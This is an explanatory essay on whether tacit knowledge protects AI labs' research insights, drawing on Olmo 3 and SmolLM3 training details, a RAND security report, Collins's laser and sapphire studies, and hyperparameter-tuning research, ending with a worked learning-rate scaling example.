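# Tacit knowledge and the limits of written protection for AI research insights

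## Research insights at AI labs and what written protection covers

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody could, so documents alone cannot pass it on. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep their research methods secret mostly by guarding written material such as code, design documents, logs and chat messages. Some of what their researchers know has never been written down. Whether this unwritten knowledge makes the methods harder or easier to keep secret depends on the kind of work involved and what a lab needs to hide.

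### How a lab makes a model

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, that reads text and predicts what comes next. Frontier labs publish little about how they set those numbers. The Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything, including data, code and training logs, so its models make a good example, though they are small by frontier standards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training.

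In pretraining, the first stage, the program goes through a huge amount of text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the error at that position is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and 2.3 when p is one tenth. The average of these errors is the loss. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. A training run is one continuous process of this kind, spread over many chips. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, went through 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days, on 512 chips at first and then on 1,024. Two much shorter stages followed, the first on 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering, and the second on 100 billion more with many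 long documents, so that the model could handle long inputs.

After pretraining, a model continues text rather than answering questions, and post-training turns it into an assistant. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, the team trained the model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. These three stages took about nine days. The team put the whole job at 56 days on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Frontier models cost far more. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations of costs climbing from $100 million through $1 billion towards $10 billion per model (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With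 Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

In the last stage, deployment, the company runs the finished model on servers for its customers, and engineers look for ways to make each answer faster and cheaper, such as storing the parameters at lower numerical precision.

People make choices at each of these stages. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person or a search procedure fixes before or during a run. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues raised it over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0006, then lowered it along a cosine curve towards a tenth of that. The 7-billion-parameter model's peak was half as high. They call this unintuitive and explain it partly by the larger batches of text used to train the bigger model. They had less theory to guide post-training, so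 they tried several learning rates. In the first post-training stage they tested four in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours.

Labs settle many choices by experiment. An ablation changes or removes only one component of a model or its training to see what that component contributes. Running many ablations at full size takes too much compute, so teams use small models or short runs and hope the results carry over. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the making of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The team ran more than 100 ablations, many of them on a 1-billion-parameter model that took a day and a half to train on eight chips. Ablations and debugging together used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. The results also need careful interpretation, because a lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model. A model trained on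 Wikipedia shows a lower loss than one trained on web pages because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict, but it may be no more capable.

The team ends up with a recipe, a written description of how it trained the model that covers the architecture, data mix, settings and schedule. The recipe can be short. Hugging Face prints the core of the recipe for its small stand-in model as a configuration file of a few dozen lines, including a data mix of 70 percent educational web text, 20 percent Python code and 10 percent mathematics, 16 layers, and a peak learning rate of 0.0005. Anyone with the same software, data and chips could start that run immediately, but they couldn't tell from the file alone which alternatives the team had tried and dropped, or why.

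One good change to a training recipe can be very valuable. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) changed the architecture of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and kept the other settings nearly the same. The new model reached the same loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and the same score on a standard test of academic knowledge with 49 percent fewer. Fewer tokens mean proportionally less computation. A lab that had kept this change secret could have trained an equal model with roughly two thirds or half of the computation its rivals needed, depending on which measure it used.

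### What counts as an algorithmic insight

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, define an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems materially more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. They sort insights by whether they apply before and during pretraining, in post-training, or in running the finished model. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation, but not computing power, raw data or model weights. It also excludes what the whole field already knows, such as backpropagation (the standard method for calculating how each parameter contributed to the error), unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

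The exclusion of weights matters because stolen weights and stolen insights are useful in different ways. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can run that model at once, whereas an insight doesn't come with a model but may improve every model the thief trains from then on.

To help a lab decide what to protect, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six characteristics on which insights differ. The first is size, which varies enormously. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no example, but gradient clipping, an old and now widely known trick, shows how small an insight can be. Occasionally a batch of text produces a huge correction to the parameters, and applying it can wreck a training run. Clipping prevents this. If the length of the correction, ‖g‖, exceeds a limit c, the software multiplies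 the correction by c/‖g‖, which shrinks it to length c and keeps its direction. Clipping takes up one line in the configuration file that Hugging Face prints, with the limit set to 1, and when the trick was new, one engineer could have explained it to another in a sentence.

At the other extreme, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. For comparison, Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public system for training one model across many chips, has 93,000 lines in its core and 269,000 in total, according to Hugging Face. Nobody could memorize that much code. Other things being equal, then, a small insight is harder to keep secret than a large one. But small insights can also be valuable. The transformer, the architecture used in nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

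Access means how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A small research group can keep an idea to itself, but a technique used in the main training run has to be shared with the engineers who run it, and each of them is another person through whom it could leave the lab.

An insight's medium is the form in which it is stored, such as source code, a design document, a slide deck for executives, the weights of a model or "tacit knowledge in experts' minds". One insight is usually stored in several media at once. A training recipe typically exists as code, as internal documentation and in the memory of the people who developed it, so a thief can target the repository, the document or the person. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match particular safeguards to particular types of insight.

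Observability is the extent to which outsiders can detect an insight by looking at the product. Anyone who used the first models that reason at length before answering could see something had changed, and rivals knew what to aim for. But a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no outward sign.

An insight is transferable if it carries over to other model families, chips or tasks. Its shelf life is the time until something better replaces it or a rival finds it independently. This may be weeks or years in a field where the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe both properties as unrelated to security but relevant to how much a thief would want the insight. They are not fully consistent about this, since they later advise tighter restrictions around techniques that score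 unusually high on either.

In this list, "transferability" means whether a trick that works on one model also works on another, not how easily one person can teach it to someone else. None of the six characteristics directly measures how much practice a newcomer needs to make an insight work. Size comes closest, but a short instruction can still be hard to carry out.

### How labs protect what is written

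Written knowledge here means anything recorded in text, code, configuration files, logs or diagrams, regardless of who may read it. Labs do not publish their security arrangements in detail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of increasingly strict measures, which give a fair picture of what is available. They think most frontier developers may already have the basic measures in place.

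Access controls decide who can open a file or a code repository. Simple controls grant permission by role. Stricter ones also check the project, the location and the state of the device, and give administrators extra powers only for a limited time and a stated reason. Encryption protects the data on a lost laptop. Other software monitors outgoing data and can block copying to a USB stick or an outside cloud account.

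A lab classifies its documents as "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted", and the label determines where a document may be stored, who approves access and what gets logged. Watermarks and tracked repositories help to trace leaks. A lab can also give different teams slightly different versions of the same training recipe, so that a leaked copy reveals its source.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented company to show how need-to-know rules protect research. A researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a secret recipe depends on that data. Without rules, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An intruder could then get the recipe through any one of those employees' accounts. If the company shares research only with people who need it, the head of the training team instead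 sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, which answers her question without giving her the recipe.

Employees with legitimate access sign confidentiality agreements, promising not to disclose what they learn, even after they leave the job. Under stricter arrangements, they sign a separate agreement for each restricted project, and departing staff are reminded of what they signed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat these agreements as a complement to technical controls, not a replacement.

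Companies can fall back on trade-secret claims when their security fails. Under United States federal law, information can count as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and its secrecy has economic value. Locks and agreements therefore help keep people out and also support the company's case in court if someone gets in anyway. In February 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a widened indictment against a Chinese national who had worked for a large American technology firm. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues summarize the case, the man uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a company. They use the case to illustrate the danger from former employees, which they attribute largely to the knowledge in researchers' minds. But the man they describe copied information onto a computer, which leaves a trail, so the case is poor evidence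 of what a person can take by memory alone.

### The double question

Nearly all of these measures apply to things that someone can copy, open, label or send. Suppose an engineer leaves a lab and takes no files. She has watched dozens of runs fail and has a sense, which she can only partly explain, of which settings are worth trying and which promising small experiments will fail at full scale. Her access ends on her last day and her confidentiality agreement still holds, but she takes her judgment to her next employer. If much of what makes a lab good is this kind of judgment, guarding documents protects the less valuable part of the secret, and a rival gains more by recruiting than by breaking in.

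A rival that steals the complete recipe still lacks the engineer's judgment, which was never written into it. The rival's own staff must get the recipe to work on different chips and with different software, and they will meet problems that the original team learned to solve without writing the solutions down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the related point that a stolen recipe is useful only to a thief with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. If a large share of the skill is unwritten, the theft helps the rival less than it seems to, or helps it later.

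If much of a lab's know-how is unwritten, the lab should worry more about resignations and less about stolen documents. Secrets could leave with the people who know them, and the documents alone might not be enough to use an insight. How far this holds will vary from one insight to the next. A few secret lines of code may need no skill from the recipient, while a pipeline of a hundred thousand lines may be nearly useless without someone who helped build it. It also matters whether a colleague could have written down the missing knowledge in an afternoon or whether it comes only with practice.

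## What tacit knowledge is, and what laboratory studies showed

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began the modern discussion of knowledge that people cannot put into words, which he summarized as "we can know more than we can tell". In his best-known example, most people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but cannot say how they do it (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, 2026). The police of Polanyi's day had a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness could build a likeness. The kit worked only because the witness could match each drawing against a remembered face, and it came with no instructions for doing that.

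Polanyi also had a political reason to care about tacit knowledge. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he feared that governments would take over science, as he thought they had in Nazi Germany and Stalinist Russia. If the skill of research exists only in people who have done research, a government cannot take possession of it. A similar argument holds that an AI lab's real secrets are in its researchers' heads, out of reach of anyone who has only the files.

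Polanyi thought that even written knowledge depends on unwritten skill, since a formula or a map means nothing to someone who cannot read it. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, contrasts this with the version that the management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka made popular in the 1990s, in which tacit and explicit knowledge are two separate stocks and a company can convert one into the other. A definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi is more useful than either for working out what a thief can take. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Carrigan, *Learning to build the bomb*, 2007).

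To an outsider, knowledge that nobody bothered to write down looks the same as knowledge that nobody could write down. Researchers have not always distinguished between the two. Gourlay, in *‘Tacit knowledge’*, counted eight uses of the phrase in empirical studies, some of which covered things that the people in question knew explicitly.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has studied since 1971 how scientists pass on skills. He complained that Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem "more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). To remove some of the mystery, Collins divides it into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book.

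Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It stays unstated because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realize what the other person needs to be told. People can make this kind explicit, at least a bit at a time.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but cannot describe. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, which Chicago Reference also uses in describing Collins's book. Collins thinks science could in principle explain this kind of knowledge explicitly too.

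Collective tacit knowledge is the kind Collins cannot foresee anyone making explicit. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes more than balance, because the rider has to judge what drivers expect of cyclists, and that depends on the society. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but not the judgment of how much a loaf may vary before customers find it unacceptable. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that for Collins this knowledge is located in the society, and individuals live off it like parasites. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disagrees, arguing that an account of how people come to understand and interpret one another can explain the same things without any knowledge that belongs to a group.

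The dispute matters less for AI labs than it might seem. Collins's collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than a firm. Researchers at two rival labs read the same papers, use the same technical language and have much the same sense of what counts as a good result, so this knowledge gives neither lab an advantage over the other. It would matter to a recipient from outside the field. Bodily skill hardly matters either, because training a language model isn't manual work.

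The remaining kind, relational tacit knowledge, consists of facts and rules that someone could have written down but didn't, because they wanted to conceal them, thought them obvious or never noticed them. An AI lab also has two kinds of knowledge that fit badly into Collins's scheme. One is practiced judgment, the ability to choose well that people gain from repeated trials, even though they cannot fully state the rule they follow. It is more like recognizing a face than riding a bicycle. The other is team knowledge, which is what a group can do together that no member could do or explain alone. It may be held by perhaps twenty colleagues, and a rival group of the same size might not have it at all.

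Secrecy is easy to confuse with tacit knowledge, but it depends on someone's intention to withhold information. A learning rate in a locked file is secret even though it is fully written down, and a thief who opens the file can read it. Collins counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge because, to the person who lacks them, they feel like any other missing know-how. However, a written secret lasts only as long as the locks hold and the owner remains determined to keep it.

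Complexity is a matter of size. Nvidia's Megatron-LM is complicated, but all 269,000 lines of it are written down. "Use a little grease" is a very simple instruction, but the reader still doesn't know how much grease to use.

Gaps in documentation can be filled with effort. For example, Carrigan reports that Iranian engineers lost a number of centrifuges before they found that the technicians assembling them had to wear gloves, a rule that fits in one line.

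One way to test whether an expert's knowledge has simply not been written down is to have the expert write down everything that seems relevant and see whether a competent stranger can succeed with it. In the early 1970s several British laboratories tried something close to this with a new laser.

### The laser that nobody built from the articles

In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It had first run the laser in 1968 and kept it classified for two years. Electricity sent through gas that dense tends to jump across in a single spark instead of exciting the gas evenly. Origin avoided this by using pulses too short for a spark to form and sending them across the tube instead of along it. This design is called the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. A TEA laser cost between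 £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built one could put together the simpler version in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) considered the TEA laser an ideal case. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then checked for any he had missed with a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a search of grant applications and a search of papers citing the original work. He interviewed people at all seven, toured their laboratories, and later did interviews at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Success was easy to judge because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

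Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Collins traced twelve such links, and in four of them someone had spent a longer period working at the laboratory that had the laser. Many attempts failed after a single visit, and the builders went back or telephoned again. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built a TEA laser, and both failed.

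The 2021 interview gives one reason for the failures. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. The long lead had too much inductance (a tendency to resist sudden changes in current) for such a fast pulse. Anyone who had visited a working laser had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and built theirs the same way.

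This is easy to explain now, but in 1971 the experts could not have been relied on to explain it. A scientist at Origin told Collins that only his own experience let him see that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Another developer had four conflicting theories of how the lasers worked. The experts also passed on mistakes. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which one recipient found impossible. But another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckoned that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

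So the study is strong evidence that know-how moved through personal contact, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have written it down. The scientists were competing and held things back. One told Collins, "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of Origin said that a published article shows that you have done something but never contains enough for others to do it. In 1974 Collins wrote that the laser articles seemed to have had no significant information content, but in 2021 he remembered very good information in the journals. He now thinks that a lot of what the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning that someone could have told them.

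There are other reasons to read the case with care. Collins chose it as an illustration and called it probably untypically suitable, since the field was so new that nobody had learned its craft as a student. Strong laboratories could also get a long way by themselves. A British government laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after Origin, and Collins mentions this as a sign that reinvention without the literature was possible. Later, an article appeared with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool. An American university group set out to follow it and began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins published before he knew whether the group succeeded.

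### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The second case is closer to a skill that is hard to write down. A crystal rings when struck, and its quality factor, Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. If the crystal vibrates at frequency f and the vibration falls to about 37 percent of its starting size in time τ, then Q = πfτ. Physicists who build gravitational wave detectors want mirrors with a very high Q because they add less noise to the signal. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Its crystals rang at around 40,000 vibrations per second, so at the highest Q the ringing would take almost an hour to fall to 37 percent. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, which corresponds to less than seven minutes.

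*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a group at Glasgow University trying to repeat the result. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. Anything that drains energy from the crystal lowers the measured Q, including friction at the clamp or between thread and crystal, leftover air, and a thread whose vibration happens to match the crystal's. A reading can therefore easily be too low by accident, but is unlikely to be too high.

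In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterward a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked for a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks without getting past about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. He came back with another one in 1999, and after a further week, in June, the Glasgow group measured more than 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on American-grown sapphire and without any Russians present.

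Some of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group was simple. They had been pumping out the air for two and a half hours before every trial. He pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum, saving the best vacuum for the final measurement. He used very short threads, which are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal, and replaced the group's steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk. He was also far more patient. When several runs gave the same Q, the group had tended to accept it, but he kept making tiny changes for days.

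Greasing the thread was harder. The thread needs a thin film of fat where it touches the crystal. Too much makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. One method was to grease a thick thread with lard, hang the crystal in it to leave a faint ring, and then rehang the crystal in fine silk placed on the ring. Another was to run the silk over the bridge of the nose or behind an ear, which worked for some experimenters and not for others. While Collins was watching, one run came out a little lower than the experimenter had hoped. The experimenter had looked at the band of grease and, from practice, could "sort of tell" that there was not quite enough.

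Collins sorts what people can learn from such visits into five kinds.

| Kind of knowledge | Why the newcomer lacks it | In the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick back, or a journal has no room for it | Possibly, how good a vacuum a trial run needs |
| Mismatched salience | The two sides attend to different details, so one doesn't ask and the other doesn't tell | Possibly, the very short thread |
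| Ostensive | Words and pictures can't convey it, but pointing, showing or feeling can | How much care to take over the clamp |
| Unrecognized | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Some of the handling of thread and grease |
| Uncognized | People do it without knowing how, as they do when speaking their native language | Nothing, since both groups already shared the language of science |

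The last row supports the point about rival AI labs. Collins found that the deepest kind of tacit knowledge did not pass between Moscow and Glasgow, because physicists in both places already had it.

The Moscow group wrote in a book published in English in 1985 that a fatty film, such as pork fat, mattered at the points where the thread touches the crystal. The book also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, though a reader could easily take it for a schematic. The recipe was in print for 14 years before anyone in Glasgow could carry it out. It did not specify how much grease to use, which of its many details needed the most attention, or how long to keep trying.

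Collins emphasizes the last of these. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian values were real, though they had not seen a high one measured, and this conviction kept them going through months of failure. He suggests that papers should report roughly how many attempts a result took, for example 17 months and 165 runs for the first success and about seven runs for each new sample afterward. Recording this takes little effort, but scientists leave it out because it looks like weakness.

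Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to tacit knowledge. Western physicists also suspected that the Russians had special crystals, perhaps grown for missile guidance, and the Cold War kept the two communities apart. An Australian group reported its own replication in July 1999, using a tungsten wire instead of silk. Pinch (2013), who had earlier written with Collins on how to measure skill, questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them. The evidence comes from a handful of laboratories and two devices, so it can show that a lack of skill can delay a competent group that has the instructions, but not how often this happens.

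### Is it just a codebook that nobody opens?

The most serious objection to the idea of tacit knowledge comes from economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. In Kimble's account, their argument depends on the codebook, a shared dictionary or set of rules that people need to read a message. They divide knowledge into what people have already articulated, what they could articulate but haven't, and what nobody can articulate. They set the last group aside as not very interesting and concentrate on the second.

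Cowan and colleagues argue that some of that knowledge only looks unwritten. A team of scientists may know its textbooks and standards so well that no one opens them unless two people disagree or somebody forgets something. An observer who sees the team doing skilled work without a manual may wrongly conclude that the skill is tacit. Cowan and colleagues think that many studies showing the crucial role of tacit knowledge made this mistake. Where there really is no codebook, they treat writing one as a matter of costs and benefits. Someone has to develop the vocabulary, write it all down and keep it up to date, and often it isn't worth the trouble.

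If they are right, much of an AI lab's know-how is less protected than it looks. A thief whose engineers have read the same literature already has the codebook. The rest is unwritten mainly because asking a colleague was easier, and it could be stolen as soon as somebody writes it down.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply to Cowan and colleagues. They think that Cowan and colleagues blur the difference between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. They point out that most useful knowledge mixes the tacit and the codified, so a body of knowledge can rarely be put entirely into writing without losing something. They also dispute the assumption that writing things down is always progress. Kimble, drawing on Paul Duguid, adds that a codebook needs a reader. If reading it takes another codebook, the explanation never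 ends, so at some point a person simply has to know how. Kimble also notes that a practice that keeps changing is hard to write down, and that once a firm has made its know-how explicit, competitors can copy it.

The laboratory cases support about half of the economists' argument. The hidden codebook explains little of what went wrong. No manual gave the right length for the laser's capacitor lead, and for a while even the people with working lasers did not know that it mattered. With sapphire, a codebook was available to anyone, but a competent group still needed to work beside someone who had done the work before. The economists' point about costs holds up well. Most of what the laser builders were missing, and a good part of what Checkhov taught, would fit on a few pages now that people know which details to mention, although how to grease the thread would not.

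In *Economics of knowledge codification*, Steinmueller (2022) stresses that new technology for recording and passing on knowledge moves the boundary between what stays tacit and what people can codify.

### From golden hands to a bought machine

A difficult procedure can also become routine without anyone writing down the skill it requires. Collins lists the ways this happens. People meet and tell each other what had not been obvious. As science advances, they learn which of their habits were important. The skill spreads through the community by contact, still unwritten, until everyone has it. Or somebody builds a device that does the job.

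One of Dennis's two examples is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but laboratories elsewhere often could not build one without one of his students. When the physicist Merle Tuve decided to build a cyclotron at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure that it worked. Tuve was a very good experimenter and thought this prudent, though he might have succeeded without the graduate. Today a company can buy a sophisticated particle accelerator for industrial use.

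The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, which makes many copies of a stretch of DNA, followed the same pattern. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train their staff to use it. The staff don't need to learn the original skill, because the manufacturer has built it into the equipment.

In the early years of PCR, a thief who had copied every article about it would still have needed skilled hands to make it work, but stealing a modern PCR machine would remove that need. Tacit knowledge may therefore protect AI research less well, because much of the equipment in AI is software.

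### Every file and no person, or a person and no file

Suppose a thief copies everything an AI lab has stored, including code, settings, training logs, design documents and years of chat messages, but none of the lab's employees join the thief. The thief's engineers are competent and know the published research.

With these files, the engineers are far better off than the British laser builders were. Scientists choose what to reveal in their articles, whereas nobody prepared these files for outsiders. The code records the settings nobody thought about as well as those people argued over for weeks, so it probably includes the equivalent of the capacitor lead. The logs show how many runs failed and how long success took, which Collins wanted scientists to publish. The engineers also know that the recipe works, so they have a reason to persist.

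They have no one to ask, and they can't easily tell which details matter in several hundred thousand lines of code and millions of messages. A recipe that lists every detail doesn't rank them by importance. They also lack whatever the lab's staff said aloud or considered too obvious to type, and the original team's practiced judgment. They may need little of that judgment to train the same model on the same chips. They will need it most if they want to build the next model instead of copying this one.

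If a researcher leaves the same lab for a competitor without taking any files, the new employer still gets the researcher's judgment and whatever they can remember. That includes any insight as short as gradient clipping and a good idea of what the old lab tried and abandoned. Knowing what was abandoned can by itself spare the new colleagues many dead ends.

A competitor that hires a researcher doesn't get the numbers. Checkhov, the expert in the sapphire case, could look at an experiment in Glasgow and say which change would improve it, but he was wrong about the quality of his own crystal until he checked the notebooks in Moscow. A researcher is unlikely to remember a full set of hyperparameters or the exact proportions of a data mix, so the competitor has to run its own experiments to recover them, and pay for the chips. It also lacks what the researcher's former colleagues knew. If one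 person handled the data, another the optimizer and a third the chip failures, hiring one of them brings only that person's share of the knowledge.

How much a new employer gains depends heavily on which researcher leaves. Someone who sat in the meetings and knows the whole plan, but never trained a model, is like the people who "had all the particulars" of the TEA laser and could not teach anyone to build it. An engineer who has seen a dozen training runs through to the end may know less of the plan but be much more useful.

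## Deep learning as a craft: tuning, tricks and research judgment

The Glasgow physicists knew the thread needed grease but not how much, and people who train neural networks have the same trouble with hyperparameters. A training recipe gives the learning rate that worked, but anyone who changes the model, the chips or the amount of text has to find a new one, and some people are much better at this than others. In 2017 a conference speech started a public dispute about whether this skill is science.

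### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an older paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said machine learning had become "alchemy". According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well in practice but were poorly understood.

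Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was running AI research at Facebook at the time, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers almost always build things before theorists can explain them, as they built steam engines before anyone had thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had already done damage once, when researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, although in practice it did.

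In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up the work, but said the problem was teaching. He wrote that LeCun was probably so good at building models because he had "run more experiments than almost any of us". In his view, newcomers could not get that skill from papers, which described models as a whole. Rahimi wanted the experts to supply simple experiments and theorems that each isolate one effect.

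The news story *Google AI Expert* reports that Rahimi and several colleagues proposed in 2018 that new algorithms be tested by ablation. Such tests are now routine. The field followed LeCun in not waiting for theory, but Rahimi's complaint about teaching was harder to dismiss, and a group that included Google researchers later made much the same one.

### Why tuning is hard to write down

In *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, Godbole, Dahl and colleagues tried to write down what they had learned about tuning, in some cases since 2006. They say people rarely document the recipes they actually use, because researchers leave the process out of papers to tell a cleaner story and engineers at companies have no time to generalize from their work. They describe a vast gulf between experts and less skilled people who use what look like the same methods, but say the experts readily admit that some of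 their habits may have no good justification.

Some of this knowledge hasn't been written down but could be, as the playbook shows. However, tuning also has features that make complete instructions hard to write.

Training settings interact. Godbole and colleagues warn that changing the batch size usually means "starting the tuning process all over again". In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) gave different components of a small language model their own learning rates and mapped where training broke down. The highest safe rate differed between components by up to several orders of magnitude. The border between stable and unstable training was jagged, and simple models could not predict it. Unless they carefully chose the limits of a random search by hand, either every run failed or the search missed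 the best settings.

Short training runs can also be a misleading guide to longer ones. The same team tried 4,842 learning rate schedules at five training lengths, and the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. A researcher who finds the best schedule for a short run and extends it will therefore miss the best schedule for the long run.

Luck also affects the results of tuning. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and often the order of the data, and the search for good settings adds more randomness. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Microsoft researchers repeated the tuning process 25 times on a translation model, trying five random combinations of settings each time. The best search reached 35.45 on a standard translation score, but a quarter of the searches scored 33.62 or below. The team averaged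 every result over five seeds, so most of this spread came from which settings each search happened to draw. Two equally careful groups with the same budget could easily have reached different conclusions. Averaging over seeds is usually too expensive for large models, so the researchers used only one seed in their biggest test.

### A worked example

Suppose a team tunes a small language model with layers 256 units wide and finds that the best learning rate is 0.004 and the best weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, is 0.1. (These starting values are invented for the example.) The team then wants a model eight times as wide and equally deep, trained with batches four times as large and on 16 times as much text. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give rules for all three changes.

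A wider layer needs a lower learning rate. AdamW, the standard optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, however large the error signal is. A unit in a layer of width n sums n inputs, so if all its weights move in a helpful direction, its output shifts by about ηn. A layer eight times as wide therefore needs one eighth of the learning rate to shift by the same amount. The input embeddings, which turn each token into numbers, don't sum across the width, so they keep their old rate. Weight decay in the hidden layers goes up eightfold, which leaves its product with the learning rate unchanged.

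The other two changes follow one rule. Random errors in k steps of size η add up to about η√k, and the rule is to keep that total constant. With batches four times as large, the same text takes a quarter of the steps, so η doubles. With 16 times as much text, training takes 16 times as many steps, so η falls to a quarter. Weight decay changes by the same factors.

| Change, applied one after another | Learning rate, hidden layers | Learning rate, input embeddings | Weight decay, hidden layers |
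|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, width 256 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Width × 8 | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| Batch size × 4 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.6 |
| Text × 16 | 0.00025 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

If the team copies the small model's learning rate of 0.004, the rate for the hidden layers will be 16 times too high and training may collapse. If they instead divide the rate by 16 for every layer, the rate for the embeddings will be eight times too low.

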